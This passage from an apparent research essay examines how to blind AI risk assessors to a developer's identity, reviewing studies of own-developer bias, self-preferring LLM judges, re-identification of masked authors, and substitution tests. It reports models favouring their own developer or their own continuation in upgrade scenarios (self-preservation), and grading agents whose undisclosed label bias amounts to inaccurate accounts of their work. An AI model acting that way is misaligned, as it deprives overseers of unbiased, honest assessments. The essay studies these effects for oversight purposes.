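When given its true identity, GPT-4o rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 for safety on average and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When given Gemini's identity, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. The GPT-powered chatbot went from 0.15 points ahead to 0.55 behind, a swing of 0.70 points. With Claude in place of Gemini, the swing was 0.41 points.

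Gemini 2.0 Flash showed smaller swings of 0.27 and 0.24 points. Even under its true identity, it rated Claude-powered chatbots as slightly safer than Gemini-powered ones and did not clearly distinguish between Gemini and GPT. Hiding Gemini's own identity from it would therefore have changed its ratings, even though the ratings it gave under its true identity showed no favouritism to correct.

Across the three kinds of advice, if one draws a random rating of each option, the option linked to the model's assigned identity comes out ahead 65.6% of the time. The researchers then repeated six of the twelve versions with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", and the figure was 64.9%. The published results for the same six versions without the instruction average about 66.2%, so the instruction removed about one percentage point of the 16-point excess over 50%.

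The instruction had more effect on GPT-4o in the word task, where it lowered the share of pairings favouring GPT over Gemini from 94% to 84%. Gemini's share stayed at 99%. Lehr and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of a real bias, since a model merely playing ChatGPT should also have played a neutral assistant. That argument isn't decisive, because a model could play one part more convincingly than the other. But if one line about identity changes a safety rating, an assessor should work without that line, whether the bias is real or acted.

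### Does this hold for newer models?

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025, so both are far behind the models a developer would use for risk assessment now. Three of the four models in the January 2026 replications are newer than both, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, is about as old as Gemini 2.0 Flash. But all four did only the word task, so the ratings of medical chatbots still come only from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

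Newer models are also better at identifying themselves. Lehr and colleagues asked four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) which model they were, sometimes with a question that assumed the wrong answer. When the system prompt gave no identity, the models named the right family in 314 of 320 answers. Removing the identity from the system prompt will probably not stop a current model from identifying itself, so blinding would have to rely mainly on hiding the subject's identity.

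Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to separate the effect of a label from the effect of writing style. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. Because the sentences were already written, style could not reveal which model had made a selection. All ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale.

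Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But some models had made better selections, and some judges were stricter than others. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the remaining preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but a further analysis of all ten that allowed the preference to differ between judges showed no clear overall effect.

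The researchers then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one another model's. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and the true source made no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label, but Claude Opus 4.7 added about 0.28 points to work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 took about 0.34 points off work labeled as another model's.

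So stating a connection still affects models from 2026, at least when the connection is between the judge and its own work. The labels didn't name a developer, and the effect of naming a shared developer might be smaller.

The direction of the effect is also less predictable than the word "self-preference" implies. In a follow-up on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24 on ten-point scales, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A risk estimate is more like a feasibility score than a novelty score because it concerns what is likely to happen. An assessor that knows of its connection to a subject might therefore be too harsh, so nobody should correct its estimate by assuming that it was too kind.

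### Grading answers with shuffled labels

The grading test by Betley and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is closer to office work. In this task, called Agentic Grading, an agent reads a file of ten questions, picks the best of four answers to each, and writes its verdicts to another file. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers, but the researchers randomly labelled the four answers to each question Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Over 250 files, an agent that judged only the answers would pick each label about 25% of the time.

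The researchers tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. Both picked the labels of the two larger models more often than those of the smaller ones. They may have used the labels as a shortcut, since better models usually write better answers. On everyday questions, each agent also preferred its own developer's larger model to the rival's. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the Claude Opus 3 label 37% of the time and the GPT-4o label 26%, while Codex picked the two equally often.

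To test whether each agent favoured its own developer's model because it considered that model more capable, the researchers asked Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate the four models' abilities. On everyday questions, Opus 4.7 rated Claude Opus 3 below GPT-4o but still chose Claude Opus 3's label more often, and GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Beliefs about ability therefore don't fully explain the pattern. But a third agent, running a Qwen model from Alibaba, also favoured the Anthropic labels, so part of Claude Code's preference may be a response to Anthropic's reputation, one that models from other developers share.

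None of the agents' messages to the user mentioned the labels as a reason for a choice. A user who wanted unbiased grades would have had to think of the problem unprompted, and might then have asked the agent to be fair. The researchers tried two such instructions on the everyday questions:

- The soft version told the agent to "load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". It removed the label bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.
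- The strict version told the agent to load only the question and answer columns. It removed the bias from both.

The strict instruction is a form of subject blinding, because an agent that follows it never reads the labels. The soft instruction lets the agent decide whether a fair assessment should include the labels. Presumably, Claude Code left them out and Codex included them. Deleting the column before the agent opens the file would be safer than either instruction, because it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

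### Judges that did not know the author

Finke and Casper had a similar problem in their study of bad news about AI companies, because models from the seven companies also judged the responses and could have had biases of their own. The researchers didn't tell the judges which model had written a response, and they checked for bias with the same regression, using the judge's developer in place of the responding model's developer. The estimates ranged from −0.005 for Anthropic's judges to +0.016 for Alibaba's, and every 95% interval included zero.

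This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that hiding the author prevented a bias, because there was no comparison group of judges who knew the author. The check also tested whether judges scored responses differently when the news story was about their own developer. The company wasn't hidden in that test, because the judges' instructions named it.

The result may therefore be better evidence about the scoring method. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models judged with the company's name visible, the intervals for their lean reached no higher than 0.013 and 0.017, less than half the lean they showed when discussing the news. They followed a detailed guide to what each score meant, which left less room for a preference to affect the scores. An assessor with a similarly detailed guide might need blinding less than one that has to produce a probability from a set of documents, although nobody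 seems to have compared the two directly.

### Withholding a name and asking a model to ignore it

An operator could leave Alder's name in the dossier and tell A to disregard it, which takes less work than redacting it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how much the effects of these two methods differ. Their experiments concern race, gender and disputes between people, so the result applies to AI risk only by analogy.

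They gave GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender to produce 520 prompts, and also wrote a version of each decision that mentioned neither. The model's answer to that version is its decision without that information, so an instruction to ignore race and gender should produce the same answer.

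The researchers measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes", ln(p(yes) / p(no)), and calculated its average distance from the blind answer.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
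| The full text, then a redacted copy to judge alone | 7.25 | 3.81 |

A distance of 3.85 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 47. A model that is almost certain can move this far without changing its verdict, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the size of the number. Every instruction left the answers further from the blind ones than no instruction did, and the request to imagine not knowing left them furthest away.

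The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, and the redacted copy made those differences undetectable. But the instructions also changed how readily the models said yes, and some overcorrected. In a decision about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women more strongly than it had favoured men. If the same thing happened with the Alder dossier, an instruction to ignore the name could turn A's 4% into 12% as easily as into 5%.

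The researchers succeeded by giving the redacted version to a separate copy of the model, which had never seen the original, and passing the copy's answer back. Both tested models mostly adopted the blind copy's answer. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than they were without the intervention, and the researchers could no longer detect a bias for or against any group.

Bias can return if a model that knows the hidden fact makes the final decision. In a second experiment, the models had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else after receiving the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. The blinded estimate of Alder's system should therefore stand after the names are revealed. If A could revise it, A might accept a low estimate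 and reconsider a high one.

Newer models may be better at disregarding what they have read. Christian and Mazor tested two older models that answered in a single word, without reasoning first. Claude Code did well with the soft instruction in Agentic Grading, but that instruction allowed the agent to avoid reading the labels, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.7 can ignore a label it has read. The neutrality instruction in the chatbot experiments required the models to ignore something they had read, and it barely worked.

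### The argument for blinding

The case for blinding an assessor has five premises:

1. Once the dossier is complete, the developer's name should not change the estimate.
2. Knowing about a connection to the subject changes some assessors' judgements.
3. Without that knowledge, the change disappears.
4. An assessor that has the knowledge can't reliably correct for it.
5. Redaction keeps the knowledge from the assessor.

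If all five are true, blinding removes an error that the assessor could not have removed by itself.

The claim that the name should not matter is the easiest to dispute, because real dossiers are never complete. If Alder has concealed incidents before, its name is a reason to distrust the incident log. The key holder can partly answer this objection by including Alder's record in the dossier under its code, for example by stating that Developer K failed to report two earlier incidents. The assessor then has the relevant history without the name, although a distinctive history can reveal who Developer K is.

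Good experimental evidence shows that knowing about a connection changes judgements, but it comes from studies of word choices, product ratings, grading and market forecasts. The effect also varies between models. For example, GPT-5.5 hardly changed its forecasts when the company was OpenAI, so blinding would have made little difference there. An operator who doesn't know whether an assessor is biased might still blind it as a precaution, much as conflict-of-interest rules apply without proof of bias.

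Removing knowledge of identity eliminated the preference in two quite different experiments, one on GPT-4o's word choices through the API and one on the selection of unlabelled stories. Hiding identity can only help with errors that depend on knowing it, not with blind spots that A shares with Alder's system.

The evidence that models can't correct themselves is consistent but mostly old, and better models are more likely to overturn this premise than any of the others. Whether redaction keeps an assessor from recognising the subject depends on what remains in the dossier.

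Even if every premise holds, blinding may not make an estimate more accurate. Suppose an assessor overestimates every risk by two percentage points but also subtracts two points for its own developer. Its estimate for that developer is correct by accident, and blinding would make it two points too high. But blinding would also make the error the same for every developer's system, so Alder's and Birch's systems could be compared fairly, and anyone who later discovered the overestimate could correct all the figures at once.

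## How hidden identities leak, and what hiding them costs

Removing Alder's name from the dossier achieves little if A can tell from the rest that the system is Alder's. Working out a hidden identity from such clues is called re-identification, and current models are good at it. A key holder can remove more details, but some of those that identify the developer are also evidence about risk.

### Routes to re-identification

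A safety dossier usually quotes the system it describes, and the quotations preserve the system's writing style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models to name the developer behind each text, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for at least 97% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 59%. Texts from the other eight developers' models were much harder to attribute, and even Fable 5.2 got only 35% right.

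Some of the clues were trivial. For example, Claude puts spaces around its dashes in news articles, and GPT leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. A key holder can standardise punctuation, but the rest of the style will remain. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a trained classifier told five chat systems apart with 97.1% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 88.9% when the experimenters shuffled the words, and 73.1% when it had only the formatting marks.

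Style can also point to the wrong developer. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the three best models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's outputs. A Claude assessor might therefore treat a Moonshot system as a related model.

Text written by Alder's staff could also reveal Alder's identity. Given one review at a time, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. If A can identify the author of an internal safety memo, it can probably identify her employer too. Having another model rewrite the memo helps only partly, because the content still contains clues.

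Distinctive facts, such as exact test scores, release dates and unusual product features, are harder to disguise than style. The best measurements of this problem come from finance, where researchers hide company names so that a model can't use what it remembers about later share prices. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) removed product names as well, because a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it.

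Even careful masking often fails to hide an identity. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, people, dates and price movements from 400 sets of company news. Commercial models still picked the right company from four candidates in the same industry 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the text. But in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten leading models were given masked market data to identify Chinese stocks, and the best had the right stock among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time, close to chance. The first result is more relevant to dossiers, because they resemble company news more than price data.

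Metadata can reveal a name that the key holder has removed from the text. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) examines TRUST, a system in which several language models rate political statements. Its components passed model names to one another in data fields, written summaries and the fact-checker's notes. The equivalents in a dossier are document properties, file names and log headers. The operator's software can also leak information. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text they had written, and an address at Alder would have broken the blinding.

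The least visible clue is how easily the assessor can predict the text. A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the entropy H = −Σ p log p measures how uncertain the model is. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. A could therefore process quotations from itself differently even when nobody asks who wrote them, although nobody has shown that this changes a risk estimate.

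### Does recognition cause the preference?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in 2024 that models favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, and that this ability correlated with a preference for it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. The models they tested chose whichever answer seemed best.

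Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, also found little sign of it. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, picked the author of a text from a list of ten and were right 10% to 11% of the time, no better than chance. At least 94% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, regardless of the actual author. Identifying the exact model is still hard. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. But the best models can now identify the major developers, which is enough to make own-developer bias possible.

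Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the hypothesis by making it harder for models to recognize their own answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one of which was its own. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In these pairs, judges were more likely to prefer an answer they also identified as theirs (r = 0.63).

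Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the right answer more often. Mistral Small's accuracy on these pairs rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human raters saw no difference in quality, and judges reacted much less to the same edits in other models' answers, so the improvement wasn't just a result of the new words making the answers worse. Both models still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three.

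Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference and self-recognition both increased, although the researchers had expected this fuller disguise to work better. The judge could still tell the answers apart by their claims, and it chose the one it agreed with.

It is therefore hard to tell whether a judge has recognized its own answer from the content or agrees with it. A judge that would itself answer "B" will prefer an answer of "B" and, if asked, will probably identify that answer as its own. Redaction can't remove this effect or the blind spots that A shares with Alder's system.

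More recent evidence also suggests that a model can favour its own work without being told whose it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered doctors' questions and each ranked all eight answers. The models placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias.

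Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from judges favoring their own answers because they are their own. A weak judge will often vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared 37,448 pairs with a control group and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded that baseline. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, the raw gaps ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, but the average gap was close to zero after adjustment for quality and strictness.

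The hypothesis probably holds for part of the effect, with shared opinions and ordinary error accounting for much of the rest. All these judges were grading text they had written, whereas A is assessing a system from a dossier about it. Recognition matters there mainly because it reveals whose system it is.

### Hiding a name in one place but not another

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) tested the effect of hiding names in only part of a system. In that system, TRUST, three models score a political statement for its argument, its respect for others and its emotional appeal, each from −2 to +2. If they disagree enough, each sees the other two models' scores and reasons and may revise its own. Names could appear alongside those scores and reasons or alongside the fact-checker's notes.

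The experiment measured whether visible names made the models move further towards their peers. Each revision counts as

signal = (new score − old score) × sign(peers' average − old score).

In one case, GPT-5.2 scored a statement 0 for argument while its peers averaged −0.5. It then lowered its score to −1, so the signal was +1. If it had raised its score to +1 instead, the signal would have been −1. The effect of visibility is the average signal with names visible minus the average with names hidden.

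| Panel | Effect when only the peers' names were hidden | Effect when all names were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.2 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

An operator who hid only the peers' names would have concluded that names made no difference. Results with names hidden everywhere suggested that visible names had increased conformity in the three uniform panels and reduced it in the mixed one. Dietrich's explanation is that the two routes had opposite effects, which cancelled out.

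The experiment is too small to establish this. It used 30 statements with five runs each, and none of the effects was statistically significant. Both halves of the experiment included the same condition with every name visible, which gives a rough measure of noise. The average signal in that condition differed between the halves by 0.062 for the Gemini panel and 0.037 for the mixed one. For each panel, this difference was larger than the effect of hiding all the names. The experiment also measured conformity in rating political speech, so it provides little evidence about the size of any bias in risk estimates. The advice to hide a name everywhere is still sensible, because a single visible mention is enough to reveal it to an assessor.

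Dietrich left the models' writing style unchanged in TRUST, reasoning that short texts written to a fixed role would rarely reveal their author. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) later tested this on TRUST's texts. Claude, with no training for the task, scored 70.4% at naming the author model on a measure where chance is 20%, and it recognised 79.1% of its own texts. Llama 3.3 scored only about 24%, so the same redaction can hide authorship from one assessor but not another.

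### Testing whether a blind held

The simplest test is to ask the assessor. Once A's estimate is final, the operator gives the blinded dossier to a fresh session of A and asks which developer made the system and how confident A is. Asking before the estimate would draw A's attention to the identity the key holder had tried to hide. Recording confidence helps because it can separate recognition from a lucky guess. Desai and colleagues found that when Fable 5.2 named a human author with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

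The operator then compares the guesses with chance, which isn't always one divided by the number of candidates. Dehkordi and colleagues calculated that a model could pick the right company from four random candidates 36% of the time by choosing the one that is usually in the news. With closely matched candidates, this fell to 28%. Similarly, a model that always answers "Claude" will score well on a set of Claude dossiers even if it can't identify them.

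Suppose A sees 90 blinded dossiers, 30 each on systems from Alder, Birch and Cedar, and names the right developer for 54. Guessing would give about 30, with a standard deviation of √(90 × ⅓ × ⅔), or about 4.5, so luck can't explain the result. If A recognises a share r of the dossiers and guesses evenly on the rest, then

54/90 = r + (1 − r)/3, and so r = 0.4.

A therefore recognised about 36 dossiers and guessed another 18 correctly.

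The next step is to compare A's risk estimates on the dossiers where it guessed the developer correctly with its estimates on the rest. Suppose A named Alder for 18 of the 30 Alder dossiers. Its estimates averaged 3 percentage points below those of B and C on those 18, and 1 point below on the other 12. That suggests the leak lowered A's estimates. The true effect would be larger than the 2-point difference, because about 6 of the 18 correct guesses were lucky. If A's estimates on those 6 were also 1 point below those of B and C, they must have been 4 points below on the 12 it recognised (12 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 18 × 3).

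The judgement may instead have caused the guess. If A associates Alder with safety, it may guess "Alder" because the system looks safe, much as the models tested by Bai and colleagues often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. The operator can check by removing the suspected clue from a randomly chosen half of the dossiers and seeing whether the estimates change.

Poor guessing doesn't prove that the blinding worked, either. G. and Lindsey found that models' explicit reports that someone else had written part of their response relied on a different internal mechanism from the drop in entropy. So a model may react to familiar text without being able to say whose it is. It may also deny authorship because it is uncertain, as GPT-5 tended to do in the study by Bai and colleagues.

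A leak does not always do harm. Dehkordi and colleagues tested a model that recognised 74% of the masked companies, and it predicted share prices no better when they gave it the names.

### What an assessor loses

Alder's safeguards, release plans and record of reporting incidents are evidence about risk, but they can also reveal who Alder is. If the dossier states that a billion people will use the system, very few developers fit the description, but an assessor without that figure may badly underestimate the possible damage.

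Research on financial text has found that company names can both mislead a model and inform it. Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news, and simulated share trades based on its judgments. For headlines from the period covered by its training data, the model did better without the company names, even though the names might have helped it remember what happened next. They call this a distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with reading the news. For later headlines, the difference was no longer significant overall, though there was borderline evidence of it for large companies.

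Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured the opposite problem, the loss of useful information when text is masked. GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company's credit within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. The researchers compared the full transcripts with two masked versions. One replaced names, numbers and similar details with placeholders. The other also paraphrased the text if a model could still identify the company, repeating this up to three times.

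| Transcript | Companies the model could still name | Rise in downgrade risk per standard deviation of its score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | not applicable | 6.1 points |
| Placeholders only | 66.9% | 4.7 points |
| Placeholders, with paraphrase if needed | 9.0% | 4.9 points |

A larger rise means the score better identified the companies that S&P later downgraded. Both kinds of masking weakened the score by about a fifth, and the masked scores added no detectable information to the score from the full transcript. Placeholders alone were the worst choice, because they lost as much information as the thorough method and left two thirds of the companies identifiable.

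Wu and colleagues give the example of a plan to lay off 10,000 people, which may be a sign of collapse at a struggling retailer but of good management at a profitable technology company. After masking, the two announcements look the same. In the experiment, roughly 40% of the lost accuracy arose because the model relied on different evidence or no longer found any, and the rest because it read the same passage differently. Keeping the numbers, or the names of people and organisations, preserved more of the original score than keeping place names did.

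The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and credit downgrades differ from AI incidents. But a developer's conduct probably matters at least as much to the safety of its systems as a company's identity does to its credit. A key holder can limit the loss by replacing exact figures with ranges, such as "between 10,000 and 100,000 accounts affected".

### Blind estimate first, name second

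A two-stage procedure can use both the blinded dossier and the full one. Once A's blinded estimate is final, the operator reveals the developer and restores the missing facts, and A gives a second estimate with reasons for any change. Readers see both estimates, so they can tell how the name and the extra facts changed the result. TRUST's design has a version of the first stage. Its software restores the model names only after the supervising component has recorded its decision, so that auditors can trace each statement to the model that produced it.

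Suppose A's estimate is 5% when blind and 4% once the name is revealed, and A explains that Alder has engineers on call at night. The operator can test this explanation by adding "Developer K has engineers on call at night" to the blinded dossier and giving it to fresh sessions of A. If they answer 4%, that fact can account for the change. If they still answer 5%, A's stated reason was not the real one, and the name may have caused the change. Without such a check, requiring reasons offers little protection, because the models tested by Betley and colleagues almost never admitted that a company's name had influenced them.

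B and C should go through both stages too. If they learn the same facts about Alder and don't lower their estimates, A's reduction looks more like bias.

The size of the change is informative but ambiguous. Wu and colleagues put the masked score M and the full score F on a common scale and define

gap = |M/ρ − F|,

where ρ is the correlation between the two, about 0.90 in their data. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well when the gap was large, so in their setting a large gap is a warning about the blind estimate. However, GPT-4o-mini had no known connection to the companies it judged. When A judges Alder, a large gap could equally mean that the name has biased the second estimate. A person should then look at the case, and neither number should win automatically.

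### Questions about AI in general

Neither blinding nor the two-stage procedure works for a question about AI as a whole, such as Kauk's question about human extinction. A key holder could replace "AI" with "Technology T", but an assessor can't judge the danger without knowing that T writes software, pursues goals and may deceive its operators, and only AI fits that description.

An operator can still blind some of the parts. For example, A could estimate how often a certain kind of access control fails without learning that the control protects an AI system. But whoever combines the parts into an overall estimate must know that the subject is AI.

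## Checking whether the answer changes when only the subject's name changes

An operator who can't hide a name reliably can leave it visible and measure its influence with a subject substitution test. A reads a dossier as a description of Alder's system and, in a separate session, reads the same dossier as a description of Birch's. The operator then compares A's two risk estimates.

Rewording the question while keeping the same subject, such as changing "How likely is a serious incident?" to "What are the odds of a serious incident?", tests only whether the assessor is sensitive to phrasing. That sensitivity can also distort a name test. When Betley and colleagues changed the company in their investment question, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate shifted by 0.1 percentage points with one wording and 3.7 with another. An operator should therefore repeat each name change in several wordings.

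### One dossier, four subjects

For A, a full test uses four versions of one dossier. They attribute the system to Alder, to Birch, to "an AI developer" and to the maker of a technology that isn't AI.

| Versions compared | What a difference may reflect |
|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | A's tie to Alder, plus anything the names legitimately tell a reader |
| Each named developer and "an AI developer" | Whether A is lenient towards Alder or harsh towards Birch |
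| "An AI developer" and the non-AI technology | A's tie to AI in general, plus real differences between the technologies |

If A estimates 6% for Alder and 10% for both Birch and the unnamed developer, it is probably lenient towards Alder. If it estimates 6% for Alder and the unnamed developer but 10% for Birch, it is probably harsh towards Birch. The unnamed version isn't perfectly neutral, though, because A may guess who the developer is. When Bai and colleagues asked models to identify authors, the models nearly always guessed GPT or Claude, so an assessor from OpenAI or Anthropic might assume that an unnamed system came from its own developer.

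Changing the developer's name can make a dossier false. If A has learned that Birch has never sold such a system, it may treat the dossier as a possible fabrication, as some Claude models did when Finke and Casper showed them bad news about Anthropic. One remedy is to collect real dossiers from all three developers and show each one under every name, so that each name is false equally often. Before changing the names, the operator should also remove other identifying clues, as for blinding. Otherwise A might identify Alder's system from its writing style even under Birch's name, give both versions the same lenient estimate, and appear unbiased.

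The non-AI version is the hardest to match. Suppose the system adjusts chemical doses at a water plant. The operator could describe it as conventional control software and keep the failure rate, the access controls and the number of people served the same, but A might still reasonably expect an AI system to fail less predictably. If the dossier records that the system deceived its testers, no conventional program fits the description. We can therefore use this comparison to study ordinary failures of narrow systems, but we can learn very little from it about loss of control over AI.

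*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's role instead of the subject's name. It gave 23 models 1,000 invented scenarios in which a new AI system scored up to five percentage points higher than the one in use. Each model decided whether to upgrade, once as the old system and once as the new one. Thirteen models favoured whichever system they were assigned in more than 40% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Some of this may be role-play, since a model told that it is the new system may respond as if its job were to argue for that system.

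These reversals were most common when the new system was less than two points better. A subject substitution test should include dossiers with mixed evidence, because an assessor may show no bias when the answer is obvious. The open model gpt-oss-20b reversed itself in 69.8% of scenarios with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot, so the operator should test an assessor at the reasoning setting it will use for real assessments.

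### Calculating the shift

In an example with a new dossier, A estimates a 6% risk of a serious incident when the dossier names Alder, while B and C estimate 9%. When it names Birch or Cedar, all three estimate 10%.

The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a change of one percentage point matters more when the risk is small. A fall from 2% to 1% halves the risk, while a fall from 51% to 50% barely changes it. On this scale, doubling a 1% risk counts about as much as raising a 33% risk to 50% (Potash, 2026, *Latent Coherence*). An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds. Potash avoids this problem by raising any answer below 1% to 1%, but that would erase differences between very small risks. For those, the operator should ask for more decimal places.

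| Assessor | Alder named | Birch or Cedar named | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | −0.55 |
| B and C | 9% | 10% | −0.12 |

A's own-developer shift is its shift minus the average shift of the others:

−0.55 − (−0.12) ≈ −0.44 (calculated before rounding).

If the name had affected A as it affected B and C, A would have estimated 9% for the Alder system. A's actual odds are about 35% lower than the odds at 9%, since e^(−0.44) is about 0.65.

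The subtraction is needed because a name can be evidence. For example, B and C may have lowered their estimates from 10% to 9% because Alder is known for fixing faults quickly. The same drop should be allowed in A's estimate. Finke and Casper's regression makes a similar allowance.

The method assumes that, without its tie to Alder, A's log-odds would have shifted as much as those of B and C. There are several ways this could be wrong:

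- A may know more about Alder. Its training data might include accurate accounts of Alder's safety work that B and C never saw. The operator can give B and C the facts that A cites and see whether their estimates fall as far.
- B and C may be biased against a rival. If an unbiased reader would have gone down to 8%, their shift should have been −0.25, and A's own-developer shift would be only −0.31.
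- A may react strongly to every name. Comparing its estimates for Birch, Cedar and the unnamed developer would reveal this.
- B has a tie to Birch, so a bias of its own could distort a comparison between Alder and Birch. Here B gave Birch and Cedar the same estimate, which suggests that it has no such bias.

In some fields, researchers can check the legitimate part of a shift against real data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, then changed one detail of each employee's profile. Changing the role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between employees in different roles, while changing the gender moved them by 0.06. Nobody has comparable incident records for AI developers, so the other assessors have to serve as the reference.

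B and C can't serve as a reference for the comparison between AI and non-AI technology. They are AI systems too, so subtracting their shift would also remove any bias that all three share. Human experts could read both versions instead, although they might have their own biases about AI.

### Noise and the number of runs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one answer per name is weak evidence of whether the name matters. Kauk asked each model his question about human extinction five times. Stable differences between the models and their reasoning settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation in estimates from a single run, but 85% when he averaged five runs.

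The operator can find the noise floor by running the test without changing the name. If two batches of answers about Alder differ by 0.2 in log-odds, a difference of 0.2 between Alder and Birch isn't evidence that the name affected the answer.

The number of runs needed depends on the noise in a single answer, σ, and on the smallest shift worth detecting, d. Suppose the operator runs A, B and C n times each under two names. If the noise is the same for all three, the own-developer shift has a standard error of σ√(3/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level,

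n ≈ 23.5 × σ² / d².

Potash's results give a rough idea of σ. He asked seven models for a probability directly and, in separate calls, for the simpler probabilities from which it can be calculated. He measured how much the gap between the direct and calculated probabilities varied across three wordings. This noise was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The questions were short puzzles, and he measured noise in a gap rather than in a single estimate, so σ for a long dossier could be quite different.

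| Noise in one answer (σ) | Runs per assessor and name for a shift of 0.44 | The same for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.34 | 15 | 270 |
| 0.64 | 50 | 960 |

A shift of 0.1 would lower a 10% estimate to about 9.1%. Few users would care about that in one report, but it could matter if the same assessor judged hundreds of systems.

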